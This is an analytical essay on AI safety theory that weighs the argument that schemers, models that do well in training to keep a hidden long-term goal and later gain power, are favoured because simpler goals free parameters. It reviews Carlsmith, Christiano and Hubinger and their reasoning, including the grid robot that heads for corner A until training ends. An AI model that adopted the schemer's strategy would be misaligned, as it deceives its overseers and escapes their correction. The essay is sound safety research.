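# Does a simpler goal free up capacity that makes scheming pay in training?

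## The argument and the terms it needs

A schemer is an AI model that performs well in training so that it can later gain power to pursue some other goal. Older texts call it a "deceptively aligned model". During training, it can behave exactly like a model with the goal its developers hoped for, because it is trying to look like one. Its behaviour therefore gives little evidence of whether it is scheming, and people who worry about scheming have turned to the more theoretical question of which kind of model training tends to produce when several kinds would all score well.

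One argument for expecting training to produce schemers is based on storage space. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so it can have a very simple one. A simple goal takes up less of the network, leaving room for abilities that can earn a higher score, and training favours higher scores. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out this argument and much of the case against it. He estimated a chance of about 25 percent that ordinary training methods would turn a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation into a schemer. By his own account, that is a gut figure, and he gave arguments from simplicity little independent weight in reaching it.

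### Parameters, reward and goals

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest language models have roughly a trillion of them. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is useless. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the parameters in small steps. At each step, it runs the network on a sample of tasks, computes which direction of change in each parameter would have improved the score, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction. A network's capacity is how much it can store and compute with its parameters. The argument depends on the assumption that capacity is limited, so that a parameter used for one job is not free to do another.

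The reward is the score that drives these updates. Strictly, the word applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and is then scored on what it did, but Carlsmith uses it for any feedback signal, including a model's error in predicting the next word of a text. An episode is roughly the period within which the consequences of a model's actions count in training, so a model loses no reward by ignoring everything after the episode ends.

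SGD changes a network in ways that raise its score, but it doesn't directly set the model's goal, which can surprise the people who trained it. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2022) recalled a game-playing agent whose trainers always put the gold coin at the edge of the screen. The agent learned to go right, whether or not that led to the coin.

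In this argument, a model has a goal if it makes and carries out plans to achieve some objective, using a representation of how the world works. Carlsmith assumes goals of this sort so that he can ask which ones training would produce. He thinks it quite likely that real models' goals would be messier, a mix of habits and rules of thumb that can't be clearly separated from the models' capabilities. If so, the phrase "the parameters that hold the goal" is a simplification.

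A model's world model is its picture of how things are and how they work. evhub divides a model into a world model, a procedure for working out how to reach a goal, and the goal itself, though he doubts that real models will divide so neatly. The division matters when counting the capacity a goal takes up. A model that looks for gold coins has to represent gold, coins, walls and doors in its world model before it can find anything, but its goal doesn't have to store all that again. The goal needs only a pointer, which is whatever makes a concept already in the world model serve as the goal. Carlsmith pictures a slot that reads "go for that", where "that" picks out the concept, though he doubts that anyone should rely on this picture much.

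### Three models that collect gold coins

Suppose a developer rewards a model for each gold coin it collects during an episode. The specified goal, meaning the one training rewards, is then to collect gold coins during the episode. Three quite different models could earn the highest reward.

A training saint pursues the specified goal for its own sake. If that goal is to collect coins, it would try to collect them even if nobody counted them.

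A reward-on-the-episode seeker is a model that pursues reward on the current episode for its own sake. It collects coins because the developer counts them. If it found a way to alter the count directly, it would no longer have a reason to collect coins.

A schemer might want there to be as many paperclips as possible, for all time. It collects coins to get a high score, which it values only as a means to that end. It expects that a low score would lead training to change its goal, whereas a high score may let the goal survive until the model, or a successor with similar aims, has the power to act on it.

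Carlsmith compares these models to people who engineer widgets. One engineer simply wants to make good widgets, another loves a good performance review, and a third wants the good review because it brings a raise and eventually a nicer house. On an ordinary day at the office all three turn out the same widgets. (The word "schemer" comes from a similar comparison by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, about an heir who has to choose someone to run the family business and cannot tell the honest candidates from those with plans of their own.)

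Not every model with a bad goal is a schemer. A model trained to get gold coins may come to want gold things in general if coins are the only gold objects in its training environment. It will score perfectly until it encounters another gold object, such as a gold cupcake. That model has the wrong goal but no strategy about training. A schemer must also understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about what happens after the episode, and believe that reward now will bring power later. The argument from spare parameters assumes that this belief would be reasonable, which is itself a matter of much dispute.

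### The five steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many different goals motivate scheming, so a schemer's goal can be very compact.
2. A compact goal uses fewer parameters.
3. Training puts the spare parameters to other uses.
4. Those uses raise reward.
5. Training is sensitive enough to the rise to favour the schemer.

Carlsmith summarizes the argument in one sentence, saying that a schemer's goal can be simpler than a training saint's, so it takes fewer parameters to store, and the model can use the ones it saves to earn more reward.

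Step 1 relies on schemers having a wider range of possible goals than other models. The training saint's goal has to be the specified goal, and the reward-on-the-episode seeker's has to be reward. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness, since any of these gives it the same reason to do well now, provided it cares about the goal over a long enough period. Training can therefore settle on whichever of these goals takes the least capacity to store. How much capacity this saves depends on what the developer is rewarding. "Get gold coins" is already a short goal, and a schemer's goal could hardly be much shorter. "Follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way" looks longer, and people who make the argument usually have a goal like this in mind.

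The argument from spare parameters is easy to confuse with the better-known counting argument, which also relies on the variety of schemers' goals. The counting argument treats the large number of possible schemers as itself a reason to expect one. In the argument from spare parameters, the variety matters only because it makes it likely that some schemer's goal takes few parameters to represent. A single schemer's goal would be enough if it were that simple.

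The argument next requires that SGD use the spare parameters to improve the network's performance, perhaps through better memory for facts or better predictions of where coins tend to lie, and that this improvement increase the reward. A network that already had more parameters than it could use would gain nothing from a few more.

Even a real gain in capacity may not determine whether training produces a schemer. That also depends on slack, which is how far a model can fall short of the best possible reward without training correcting it. Carlsmith compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits dip, and high slack to one that keeps its staff as long as they bring in some money now and then. With little slack, a slightly more capable schemer might displace a slightly less capable saint, but with a lot, either could survive, and the difference between them would matter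 little next to everything else that affects training. Carlsmith does not know how much slack to expect, but he tentatively guesses that the early phase, in which a language model learns to predict text, leaves less of it than the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Simplicity as a means to reward

Simplicity also appears in other arguments about scheming, and some of these could fail while others hold. Carlsmith separates two ways a property such as simplicity could affect what SGD produces. It may be a "contributor to reward", in which case SGD selects only for high reward, and simplicity matters only as far as it helps a model get more. Or it may be one of the "extra criteria", which SGD favours regardless of reward. If two models earn the same reward and training reliably produces the simpler one, an extra criterion is affecting the result. Machine-learning researchers call these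 extra criteria inductive biases.

The five steps treat simplicity only as a way to increase reward. This is an advantage because it is uncontroversial that SGD selects for reward, while its other biases are poorly understood. But it also makes the argument depend on how much reward a simpler goal adds, which a argument could avoid if it assumed that training also favors simplicity directly. If training halved a model's probability for every additional bit needed to describe it, a goal ten bits shorter would make a model about a thousand times more likely, regardless of the network's size or whether the saved bits were useful for anything else. If simplicity matters only through reward, the benefit of saving ten bits is the extra reward the model can get by using them elsewhere, which may be close to zero in a very large model.

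Hubinger has questioned how deep the distinction goes. In discussion with Carlsmith, he argued that finding the model with the highest reward for a given level of inductive bias and finding the model the biases favour for a given level of reward are two views of one problem. Carlsmith was not convinced. He compared the situation to a house buyer who hunts hard for the lowest price but also has other criteria that nobody understands well. Anyone guessing which house the buyer chose would do better to start with the prices. That seems right as advice about where to look first, but it does not show that the other criteria are weak.

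"Simple" also has two meanings here. Parameter simplicity is how few parameters a network uses to implement something. Description length is the length of the shortest program that could state the same algorithm, however long that program takes to run. An algorithm with a short description may still need many parameters. For example, a program can repeat one operation a thousand times with a single short loop, while a network that passes its input once through a stack of layers may need separate parameters for each repetition. Description length also depends on the programming language. Only parameter simplicity counts directly for the argument from spare parameters, because a shorter description frees nothing for other uses unless it also means fewer parameters. Carlsmith leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity, which is difficult because one parameter can take part in many jobs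 at once.

### The reply from size

The main reply is that the saving in step 2 is too small a share of a large model for steps 4 and 5 to hold. A large network represents an enormous number of concepts, along with everything else it can do, so no single concept can take up much of it. Pointers shrink the saving further. To collect coins convincingly, a schemer has to represent what gold coins are and what the developer rewards, so its world model contains the same concepts as the training saint's. It therefore saves only the difference in capacity between the saint's pointer and its own, if some concepts take less capacity to point at than others. Carlsmith estimates that this difference is a minute fraction of a trillion-parameter model, and he suspects that a schemer's extra reasoning uses more capacity than its simpler goal frees.

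How much capacity a simpler goal frees, as a share of the whole, depends on the size of the network. In an invented example, a training saint's goal occupies 100 parameters and a schemer's goal occupies 1, so the schemer saves 99. That saving is 9.9% of a network with 1,000 parameters, but only about one ten-billionth of a network with a trillion.

| | Network of 1,000 | Network of a trillion |
|---|---|---|
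| Parameters left for other uses, training saint | 900 | 999,999,999,900 |
| Parameters left for other uses, schemer | 999 | 999,999,999,999 |
| Schemer's advantage | 11% | about 0.00000001% |

The argument seems right for the small network. Eleven percent more capacity for everything else could easily mean more coins, and almost any training process would favor that. In the large network, the advantage is about one part in ten billion. For the saving to be as large a share there, the saint's goal would have to fill about a hundred billion parameters, which is hard to believe of any goal a person could state in a sentence.

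The small network also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Suppose that 95 of the saint's 100 parameters describe what a gold coin is and the other 5 are the pointer. The schemer needs those 95 as well, so it saves only 4 parameters, less than half a percent of even this 1,000-parameter network. The argument is most persuasive for small networks, but a network of 1,000 parameters could not scheme. A schemer has to understand the training process, the people who run it and what power would be good for, and a model that can represent all this is bound to be large.

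However, one part in ten billion of the parameters is still more than zero, and it need not produce an equally small change in reward. The reply therefore also has to assume that, in real networks, reward rises slowly enough with added parameters, and training is insensitive enough to small differences in reward, that a difference of this size could not decide which model emerges.

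## 2018 to 2022: Early arguments about size and hidden goals

In 2018 the safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an agent with aims of its own. He suspected that it could not, because a shortage of space would tend to eliminate hidden goals. This is roughly the opposite of what the argument from spare parameters predicts. Over the next four years other researchers, chiefly Evan Hubinger, argued that simplicity favours schemers, but they mostly measured simplicity by description length.

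### The smallest circuit

In *Open question*, Christiano imagines someone searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, to make future predictions. The search may find what he calls a daemon, an agent that predicts well perhaps because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. If conditions change, the agent may start issuing "predictions" that serve its own ends. Such an agent is a schemer, and the search corresponds to training.

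He was fairly convinced that such agents are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight, however long they take to run. His intuition was that the problem came from "too much compute", so he asked what would happen at the other extreme, where the search selects only for economy.

A boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates with no loops. Its size is the number of gates. Each gate runs once per input, so the size measures both how much the circuit contains and how much it computes.

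If a circuit contains an agent that predicts well only as a means to something else, it needs gates to work out whether the agent should predict well. During the search, the answer is always yes. Another circuit could make the same predictions with that answer built in. It would need fewer gates, and its answer could never change, so the circuit containing the agent is not the smallest. In the coin example, the gates that connect coins to reward, and reward to paperclips, could be removed, leaving only the goal of collecting coins.

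A compact goal doesn't help the agent here. The rival has everything the agent uses to predict well but leaves out the agent's final goal and the reasoning that leads from it, so the rival is smaller even if that goal takes only one gate.

Christiano offered this as an intuition and gave reasons why it would be hard to prove. Nobody had a good definition of a daemon. The parts of a real circuit may also be too tangled to separate the agent's plotting from its predicting. In the extreme case, cryptography could hide the agent's workings so well that no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. That rules out the most natural kind of proof, a method for shrinking any circuit that contains an agent, though a smaller circuit might still exist. He also didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods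 strongly favour simple algorithms, for instance by using the same weights in many places.

A commenter who signed as Eli, and warned that the comment was probably incoherent, applied the argument to humans. If evolution is the training process, the specified goal is to spread one's genes. Humans want other things, which served that goal well enough in the environment where they evolved. Eli asked whether removing everything in a human that doesn't help spread genes would produce a smaller creature that spreads them better. Eli had no strong view and offered no measurements, but guessed that the goals would account for almost none of the difference in size, which would mean that simplifying a goal frees up little capacity.

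Eli's example also fits Christiano's account poorly in another way. People pursue what they want, and their genes spread as a side effect. They don't have one part that tries to spread their genes and another that waits for a chance to work against that. When the hidden goal itself produces the good performance, it's much less clear what the smaller circuit would leave out.

### A circuit that learns

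Hubinger tried to answer Christiano's question in September 2019, in work he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. He took the opposite view, arguing that the smallest circuit could produce a schemer.

He granted that a strong enough penalty on computation looked like a promising way to favour a training saint over a schemer, because a schemer has to keep checking whether it is still in training and a saint doesn't. To get around this, he looked for tasks whose smallest solution is itself a form of machine learning, such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". If there are only a few such tasks, a circuit can store the answers. As the number of tasks grows, the stored answers need more gates, while a circuit that learns from the examples stays the same size, so past some number of tasks the learner is smaller.

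The proof takes a few lines. Call the learner *L*, and let it be the smallest circuit whose average reward over a set of tasks reaches some bar *B*. By assumption, *L* works by searching for a good policy for the task in front of it and then running what it finds. Suppose that on one of the tasks, the search finds a schemer. Now define a single large task that begins by drawing one task at random from the set. For any circuit *c*,

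reward of *c* on the large task = average reward of *c* over the tasks in the set.

The two conditions are the same, so the smallest circuit that reaches *B* on the large task is *L* again. On some of its inputs, *L* finds a schemer and runs it.

One commenter noticed that the proof uses no fact about scheming. The same reasoning shows, for any property, that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with that property. The argument applies to schemers only because it assumes that learning is sometimes the most compact solution and that such learning sometimes produces a schemer.

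Another commenter doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write down a good rule themselves, the commenter argued, but the smallest circuit is by definition the best there is, so it isn't limited by what people know. If making the circuit as small as possible removes scheming because scheming is wasted work, it should also remove the search and leave only its result. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. He thought that with enough different functions to handle, it would be hard to beat something like gradient descent, which is a search. This seems plausible for that task, but it is harder to say whether it holds for the tasks on which a search would find a schemer.

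Even under both assumptions, much of Christiano's intuition holds. Hubinger accepted that *L* is in some sense trying to do the right thing. The schemer arises because the most economical way to search does not return the most economical policy. If *L* searches for short programs, it can find a schemer that is short but slow. The pressure toward schemers therefore comes from the search favoring short descriptions, not from a shortage of gates. Hubinger concluded that a penalty on computation could not be the whole solution but might be part of one, and he warned that the example didn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning.

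### Modelling the goal without adopting it

Three months earlier, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) had set out the more general worry about trained models that are themselves optimizers. Hubinger defined optimizers on the podcast AXRP (2021) as systems that internally search through possible plans or actions according to some objective. Training selects these models by their behavior and has no access to their objectives.

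They illustrate scheming with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the robot only after the first two. If it heads for B at once, training gives it the goal of reaching A, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B three times. A robot that knows all this will go to A until training ends.

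To behave this way, the robot has to know that training rewards A. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can get this information. SGD can build it into the model's goal, or the model can learn it as a fact about the world. Once the model has learned the fact and acts on it for its own reasons, it already does what training rewards. It no longer makes the mistakes that would have pushed its goal toward A, so SGD gains little by also storing A as a goal. The model's old goal may then stay fixed, or "crystallize" in their term.

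Hubinger and colleagues allow that a crystallized goal may still drift at random, and that it may change if training directly favours short descriptions or fast computation. The argument from spare parameters would require a third exception. If a smaller goal earned more reward by freeing parameters for other things, the goal would still affect performance, and SGD would keep shrinking it. They don't mention any such pressure.

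They do claim an advantage in description length. A model that holds the specified goal as its own has to start with a complete version of it, whereas a schemer can look up the details in its surroundings. They use human evolution to show how long the complete version can get. Early humans had no way to infer from their senses that DNA existed, so a human who wanted above all to spread DNA would have needed an inborn model of it. Food and pain have much shorter descriptions because they relate directly to what humans sense. An aligned model gets the same advantage if its goal points to whatever its world model represents as the specified goal. Hubinger and colleagues say this explicitly, but they doubt that training would produce such a model. A model needs to understand the specified goal before it can point to it, and by then, if it also cares about what happens after the current episode,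 it has what it needs to scheme.

This paper contains several pieces of the later argument but doesn't connect them. In one passage, it notes that a network's size puts a hard limit on how complex its behaviour can be, so training that selects for performance will "squeeze out" as much as it can from the available capacity. This is very close to step 3, in which training puts spare parameters to use. But the passage explains why training might produce an optimizer at all, since a procedure for finding good moves takes less room than a long list of them, and doesn't compare one goal with another. Elsewhere the paper observes that many more misaligned goals than aligned ones fit the training data, so some misaligned goal is probably simpler. This is step 1, with simplicity measured by description length.

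Hubinger and colleagues raise a different concern about capacity and misaligned goals, which is that a network that is too small may fail to represent the specified goal accurately and learn an approximation instead. More capacity makes this less likely. In a footnote, they say it's unclear how capacity would affect schemers.

The paper does argue that a simpler goal frees computing time. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation and think about where to put its feet. Training might favour goals of this kind because they leave more computation for planning, even if they match the specified goal imperfectly. A schemer that wants paperclips doesn't get this benefit, because its goal has no direct connection to the task. It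 must work out what training rewards and also watch for chances to defect. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that when computation is limited, a schemer may have less of it left for the task and so perform worse. They don't know by how much, and they suggest that on complex tasks the extra computation could be small compared with what the task itself requires.

In 2020 the researcher Mark Xu restated the case by comparing how many models of each kind there are, and argued that SGD would not correct the imbalance. As a model's goal approaches the specified one, each further correction brings less benefit. When the two goals agree in 99 percent of cases, correcting the rest improves the score very little, so training becomes very slow. Meanwhile the model keeps learning about the world, including how training works, and may begin to scheme before its goal is right. Xu's point about shrinking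 returns also counts against the argument from spare parameters, because if SGD is slow to fix a goal that is wrong in 1 percent of cases, it should be even slower to act on the benefit from a few freed parameters.

### World model, procedure and goal

Hubinger gave the most explicit version of the argument from simplicity in a 2022 talk, which he posted as evhub. He considered two pictures of how training works. In the first, the order in which a model learns things strongly affects the final model. In the second, training reaches much the same solution by any route, and its biases determine which solution that is. The argument from simplicity belongs to the second picture, which he slightly favoured at the time.

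He compared three kinds of model that behave perfectly in training, using an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it turns out to require. Blaise Pascal follows it to stay out of hell and would rather be doing something else. In the terms used here, Jesus is a training saint with a complete copy of the specified goal, Luther is a training saint with a pointer to it, and Pascal is a schemer.

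To compare them, Hubinger added up the complexity of the three parts into which he divides a model:

complexity of the model = complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimization procedure + complexity of the goal.

He assumed that training is hard enough that no model can do well without understanding the world and what the developer wants. Models in all three classes then need essentially the same world model and planning procedure, so any difference in their complexity comes from their goals. Each class contains many possible models, but if every extra bit of description makes a model much less likely, the simplest member of a class accounts for most of that class's probability. It is therefore enough to compare the simplest goal in each class.

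| Model | What its goal has to specify | As the specified goal grows more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Saint with a full copy | The entire specified goal | Cost rises with it |
| Saint with a pointer | The simplest description that always picks out the specified goal | Cost rises, more slowly |
| Schemer | The simplest goal that concerns the long term | Cost stays the same |

The argument depends on the last row. A schemer that wants paperclips has the same goal whether the developer rewards it for collecting coins or for advising governments. Only what it has to do in the meantime changes, and it can work that out from its world model, which all three models need anyway. As an invented example, suppose the schemer's goal takes 30 bits. If the specified goal takes 20 bits, the saint with a full copy is simpler than the schemer. If the specified goal takes 2,000 bits and the shortest reliable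 pointer to it takes 200, the schemer is simpler than either saint, and making the specified goal more complicated widens the gap.

The 200 bits for a pointer may look high. Hubinger's reason for thinking a good pointer is expensive is that the obvious ones fail. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very cheap pointer to its mother, which works until a human hatches the egg. A model could likewise point to what a certain person says, or to what a certain computer records, and training hard enough to expose the difference would penalize each. Someone in the audience suggested pointing to the reward signal. Hubinger answered that a model could understand even this in several ways, for example as the output of a mathematical function or as the state of some transistors, and that training could include cases in which these come apart from what the developer wants. (The schemer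 avoids this problem because it has no fixed pointer to get wrong. When it learns that the developer meant something else, it changes its behaviour at once.)

He didn't know how large the schemer's advantage was. He described alignment as "some number of bits underwater" and thought it mattered greatly whether the number was ten or ten thousand. He also didn't claim that simplicity was training's only bias.

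### Could an aligned model use the same pointer?

In the first comment under the evhub talk, Robert Kirk objected to the claim that the complexities of the saint's and schemer's world models cancel out. The schemer's world model has to represent the specified goal. If the saint's world model doesn't, the schemer's is more complex and the two don't cancel. If it does, the saint's goal can point to that representation, which takes about as much complexity as pointing to paperclips. In either case, most of the schemer's advantage disappears.

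Kirk also questioned whether the schemer's long-term goal takes little capacity. To have such a goal, a model needs a concept of the long term and the ability to plan that far ahead. Some of the goals a model picks up early in training may also be tied to the episode. For example, "Start wrapping up this task" makes sense only near the end of an episode.

In a later exchange with Kirk, Hubinger answered by distinguishing weights from activations. The weights are the network's parameters, which stay fixed while it runs. The activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. A pocket calculator can compute the product of 7,391 and 46 without having stored it. Similarly, a schemer can work out during each run what the developer wants, so its pointer to the specified goal exists only in its activations. The saint's pointer is its goal, so it has to be in the weights.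 The schemer also doesn't need extra weights for its strategy, because any capable planner with a long-term goal would conclude that it should play along.

Kirk was not satisfied, because working out the specified goal on every run would use capacity, and storing the result might use less. More importantly, a saint could use the same procedure as a schemer to find out what training rewards, and have the goal "do what that procedure outputs". The two models would then go through the same derivation and differ only in their reason for doing so.

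He later reported that Hubinger had persuaded him in conversation, but only for the case where training reaches the same solution by any route and favours only short descriptions. In that case, the world model might be extremely compact, perhaps little more than the laws of physics, with all the difficult computation done as the model runs. The world model would then contain no ready-made concept of "what the developer wants" for a goal to refer to. A saint would have to spell the goal out, whereas a schemer could start from something trivial and reason its way to the rest.

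This seems right for that imaginary model, but it's a poor description of the networks people actually train. A large language model has far too little computation per run to derive human wishes from physics each time someone asks it a question, so it stores a great deal about people in its parameters. A goal can then point to concepts the network already has, and Kirk's original objection regains much of its force. Hubinger's remaining point is that picking out exactly the right concept is difficult.

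### A shorter description is not a smaller network

Even if Hubinger was right that the schemer's description is shorter, the argument from spare parameters also requires the schemer to use fewer parameters, and he gave no support for that in his talk. An audience member said that Pascal, the schemer, seemed to have more to do than the others, with his own goal, a model of training and the reasoning that connects them, so the network ought to be larger. Hubinger replied that for the moment he was "not considering how large the model would have to be", only how hard it was to specify. He had answered a similar question earlier by saying that a schemer has to do more computation but is not more complex.

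He returned to size when discussing speed, meaning how much computation an algorithm takes when it runs. A network's size limits how much it can compute in one pass, so he treated a preference for the fewest parameters as a preference for speed. By his own account, that preference works against schemers. The saint with a full copy acts on its goal directly, while the schemer first has to reason from paperclips to the value of doing well in training, and from there to the task. This repeats Christiano's circuit argument, with the extra reasoning now counted against the schemer.

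Hubinger didn't find this very reassuring, because he thought that a strong preference for speed would produce bad models. He cited an experiment that varied the size of the internal representation in translation networks. As the networks grew, their errors on new text peaked at about the size where they first fitted the training data almost perfectly, then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The smallest network that fitted the training data was therefore about the worst on new text. Hubinger concluded that developers will keep building networks much larger than the minimum, which are large enough to run short but slow algorithms.

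That may well help schemers, since it relaxes the limit that counts against them. But it also removes the shortage that the argument from spare parameters depends on.

Elsewhere in the talk, Hubinger assumed that the extra reward is zero. He said that, when the order of learning matters, a model that is already scheming performs equally well whether it cares about gold coins, stamps or paperclips, so SGD wouldn't push it towards a different goal, except through any penalty training places directly on the parameters. This couldn't be exactly true if a more compact goal freed capacity that raised reward. By 2022, the published case for schemers included a reason to expect their goals to have short descriptions, but no reason to expect the shorter descriptions to raise reward. The following year, Carlsmith used Hubinger's three-part division and explained how they might.

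## 2023: The argument from reward, and the estimate that the saving is tiny

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* contains both the argument from spare parameters and the main reply to it, that the saving is tiny. Of the reasons he considered why training might favor simplicity, the one he found most compelling was that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free, which the model can use to earn reward. He then estimated that a schemer could save about a million parameters out of a trillion by one way of counting, and about 50 by another.

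### Why free parameters seemed the best reason

Training might also favour simple algorithms directly. Carlsmith mentions experiments suggesting that a network with random parameters is more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. Training would then have a bias towards simplicity before it had rewarded anything. He hadn't looked into this work in depth.

Even if the experiments are right about functions, the result may not extend to goals. A bias towards simple functions may help networks because patterns in the world tend to be simple. If a row of dots lies roughly on a line, extending the line is a better guess about the next dot than drawing a wild curve. Carlsmith points out that this explanation doesn't carry over easily to goals. Unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal for a simple goal to be a better guess at. Training could still favor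 simple goals, but a bias towards simple functions is weak evidence that it does.

The argument from free parameters applies whatever the goal is about, so it doesn't need that step. The benefit can also be measured in the same units as the drawback of a schemer's extra reasoning, because both change how much reward the model gets.

The saving still depends on how complicated the specified goal is, and Carlsmith notes that it need not be complicated when comparing schemers with other kinds of misaligned model. Hubinger and others argued in 2023 that "minimize next-token prediction error" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If so, a schemer saves almost nothing while a language model is learning to predict text. For his estimates, though, Carlsmith assumes, in the argument's favor, a specified goal like "follow instructions in a helpful, harmless, and honest manner".

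### A million parameters for honesty

GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, seems to represent a very large number of human concepts, and it does a great deal else as well. Carlsmith assumes that a model of this kind has about a trillion parameters. No single concept can then be very expensive, and he puts a rough figure on the cost of one:

- The model has 1,000,000,000,000 parameters.
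- At most 1 percent of them, or 10,000,000,000, represent concepts as complex as honesty.
- The model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. (Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words.)
- 10,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters for each concept.

If a schemer's goal takes one parameter and a saint's goal has to contain the concept of honesty, which takes a million, the schemer saves 999,999 parameters, or about one millionth of the model. Carlsmith thought this estimate was quite conservative. If the model has 500,000 concepts instead of 10,000, the saving falls to 20,000 parameters, or one 50-millionth of the model.

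The million parameters he calls a maximum is an average, because he gets it by dividing a total by a number of concepts. Honesty could easily take more parameters than the average concept, since it involves belief, assertion and intent, but his assumptions limit how many more. If 10,000 concepts share ten billion parameters, at most 100 of them can take a hundred times the average, or a hundred million parameters each, which is one ten-thousandth of the model. Even if honesty used all ten billion, it would take up only 1 percent of the model.

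The 1 percent is also a guess. If every parameter in the model went to such concepts, the average would rise to a hundred million parameters, again one ten-thousandth of the model.

The division also has an error in the other direction, which makes the saving look too large. It gives each concept its own parameters, but a network probably uses many of the same parameters to represent honesty, sincerity and fraud. Leaving honesty out would then free only the parameters that no other concept uses.

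### The schemer needs the concept too

The million parameters would store a second copy of the concept of honesty inside the goal. But a schemer that is trying to appear honest needs the concept too, as the coin collector did, so it can save only the parameters used for the pointer from the goal to that concept.

Carlsmith considered this more important than the estimate. He suspected that turning a known concept into a goal costs extremely little, because SGD may be able to reuse the parameters that represent the concept. His analogy is with pleasure and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of beauty that is imperfect and impermanent. Wabi-sabi may be the harder idea to learn. Once someone has learned both, it isn't obvious that aiming at wabi-sabi takes more brain than aiming at pleasure. (Achieving it may well be harder, but that's a separate matter.)

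This means step 2 doesn't automatically follow from step 1. A goal can concern something very complicated and still take almost no capacity to adopt. A simpler goal saves capacity only if some concepts take less capacity to point to than others, and Carlsmith looked for a way that could be true.

He borrowed an illustration from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in which the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database, starting with those that take the fewest parameters to store. Pleasure might take 23 parameters and be number 15, while wabi-sabi might take 10,000 and be number 125,355. A goal only has to give the number of the concept to pursue, so smaller numbers make shorter goals. In binary, 15 has four digits and 125,355 has seventeen. Storing wabi-sabi therefore takes almost 10,000 more parameters than storing pleasure, but pointing to it in a goal takes only 13 more bits.

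Real networks may not work like this, and Carlsmith saw no clear reason why a concept that takes little capacity to store should also take little to find. But the argument doesn't need that connection. Some concepts may be easier to point to for whatever reason, and a schemer can have whichever long-term goal is easiest. In another example, the specified goal is number 12,634 in the database and reward is number 35,364. If some goal between 1 and 100 motivates scheming, training can select it, which saves at least 7 bits compared with the specified goal and at least 9 compared with reward. Carlsmith thought this was probably the best way to argue from simplicity, as long as nobody takes the database too literally.

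### Fifty bits

To see how large the saving could get, Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts (about a quadrillion), any of which could become its goal. A string of 50 binary digits, or bits, can take 2^50 values, enough to give each concept its own label. A reasonably efficient system therefore needs at most about 50 bits per concept on average.

He then assumes that the simplest goal of a non-schemer has a label of about average length, and that storing one bit takes one parameter. Pointing to that goal costs at most 50 parameters more than pointing to the schemer's:

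50 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 1 ÷ 20,000,000,000

The schemer saves one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith offered this as an "intuition pump" and expected the details to get tricky.

The assumed number of concepts is very generous, at about a thousand for every parameter. This hardly affects the estimate, because doubling the number of concepts adds only one bit to each label. A model with 500,000 concepts would need 19 bits for each label.

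His derivation of the limit of 50 gives the schemer no advantage. If every concept has a 50-digit label, so does the schemer's goal, and it saves nothing. The schemer benefits only if labels differ in length, and then shorter labels for some concepts mean longer ones for others. Suppose the label for one long-term goal is the single digit 0. All other labels then have to start with 1, or it would be unclear where a label ends, and they need about 51 digits each. The schemer saves 50. So the full 50-parameter saving requires something like a network that uses its shortest label for a goal that happens to motivate scheming, and it's hard to see why a network would do that.

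### How far off could the estimate be?

Real networks probably use their parameters less efficiently than an ideal code. Some of this waste would cancel out. If making any concept into a goal took 10,000 parameters, the saint and the schemer would both need them, and the schemer would save nothing. The waste increases the saving only if it adds more parameters to the saint than to the schemer, for example if every extra bit took a hundred parameters to store. The saving would be smaller if each parameter held more than one bit.

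Assuming an average-length label probably makes the estimated saving too large. With a quadrillion concepts, the average one has no word for it. Honesty and reward come up constantly, so an efficient system would give them short labels.

The error could go the other way if the specified goal is unusually exact. Hubinger argued that the obvious pointers to what a developer wants tend to pick out something slightly different, such as what a certain computer records. The short labels might then belong to near misses, and the right concept might need a very long one. A schemer's own goal doesn't have to be that exact, since one long-term goal will motivate scheming as well as another.

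A goal may also combine several concepts. "Follow instructions in a helpful, harmless, and honest manner" contains at least four, and the model has to represent how they fit together. The invented cases below show how much these changes could matter.

| Assumption | Parameters saved | Share of a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's estimate | 50 | 1 in 20 billion |
| 500,000 concepts, 19 bits each | 19 | 1 in 53 billion |
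| Each bit takes 100 parameters | 5,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| The goal combines 20 concepts | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| The goal combines 500 concepts | 25,000 | 1 in 40 million |
| 500 concepts, and each bit takes 100 parameters | 2,500,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

A goal of 500 concepts is roughly a page of text with no unnecessary words. Even if the model used a hundred times more capacity than it needed to store that goal, the saving would be far less than a thousandth of the model. The estimate of 50 could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but that would weaken the reply only a little.

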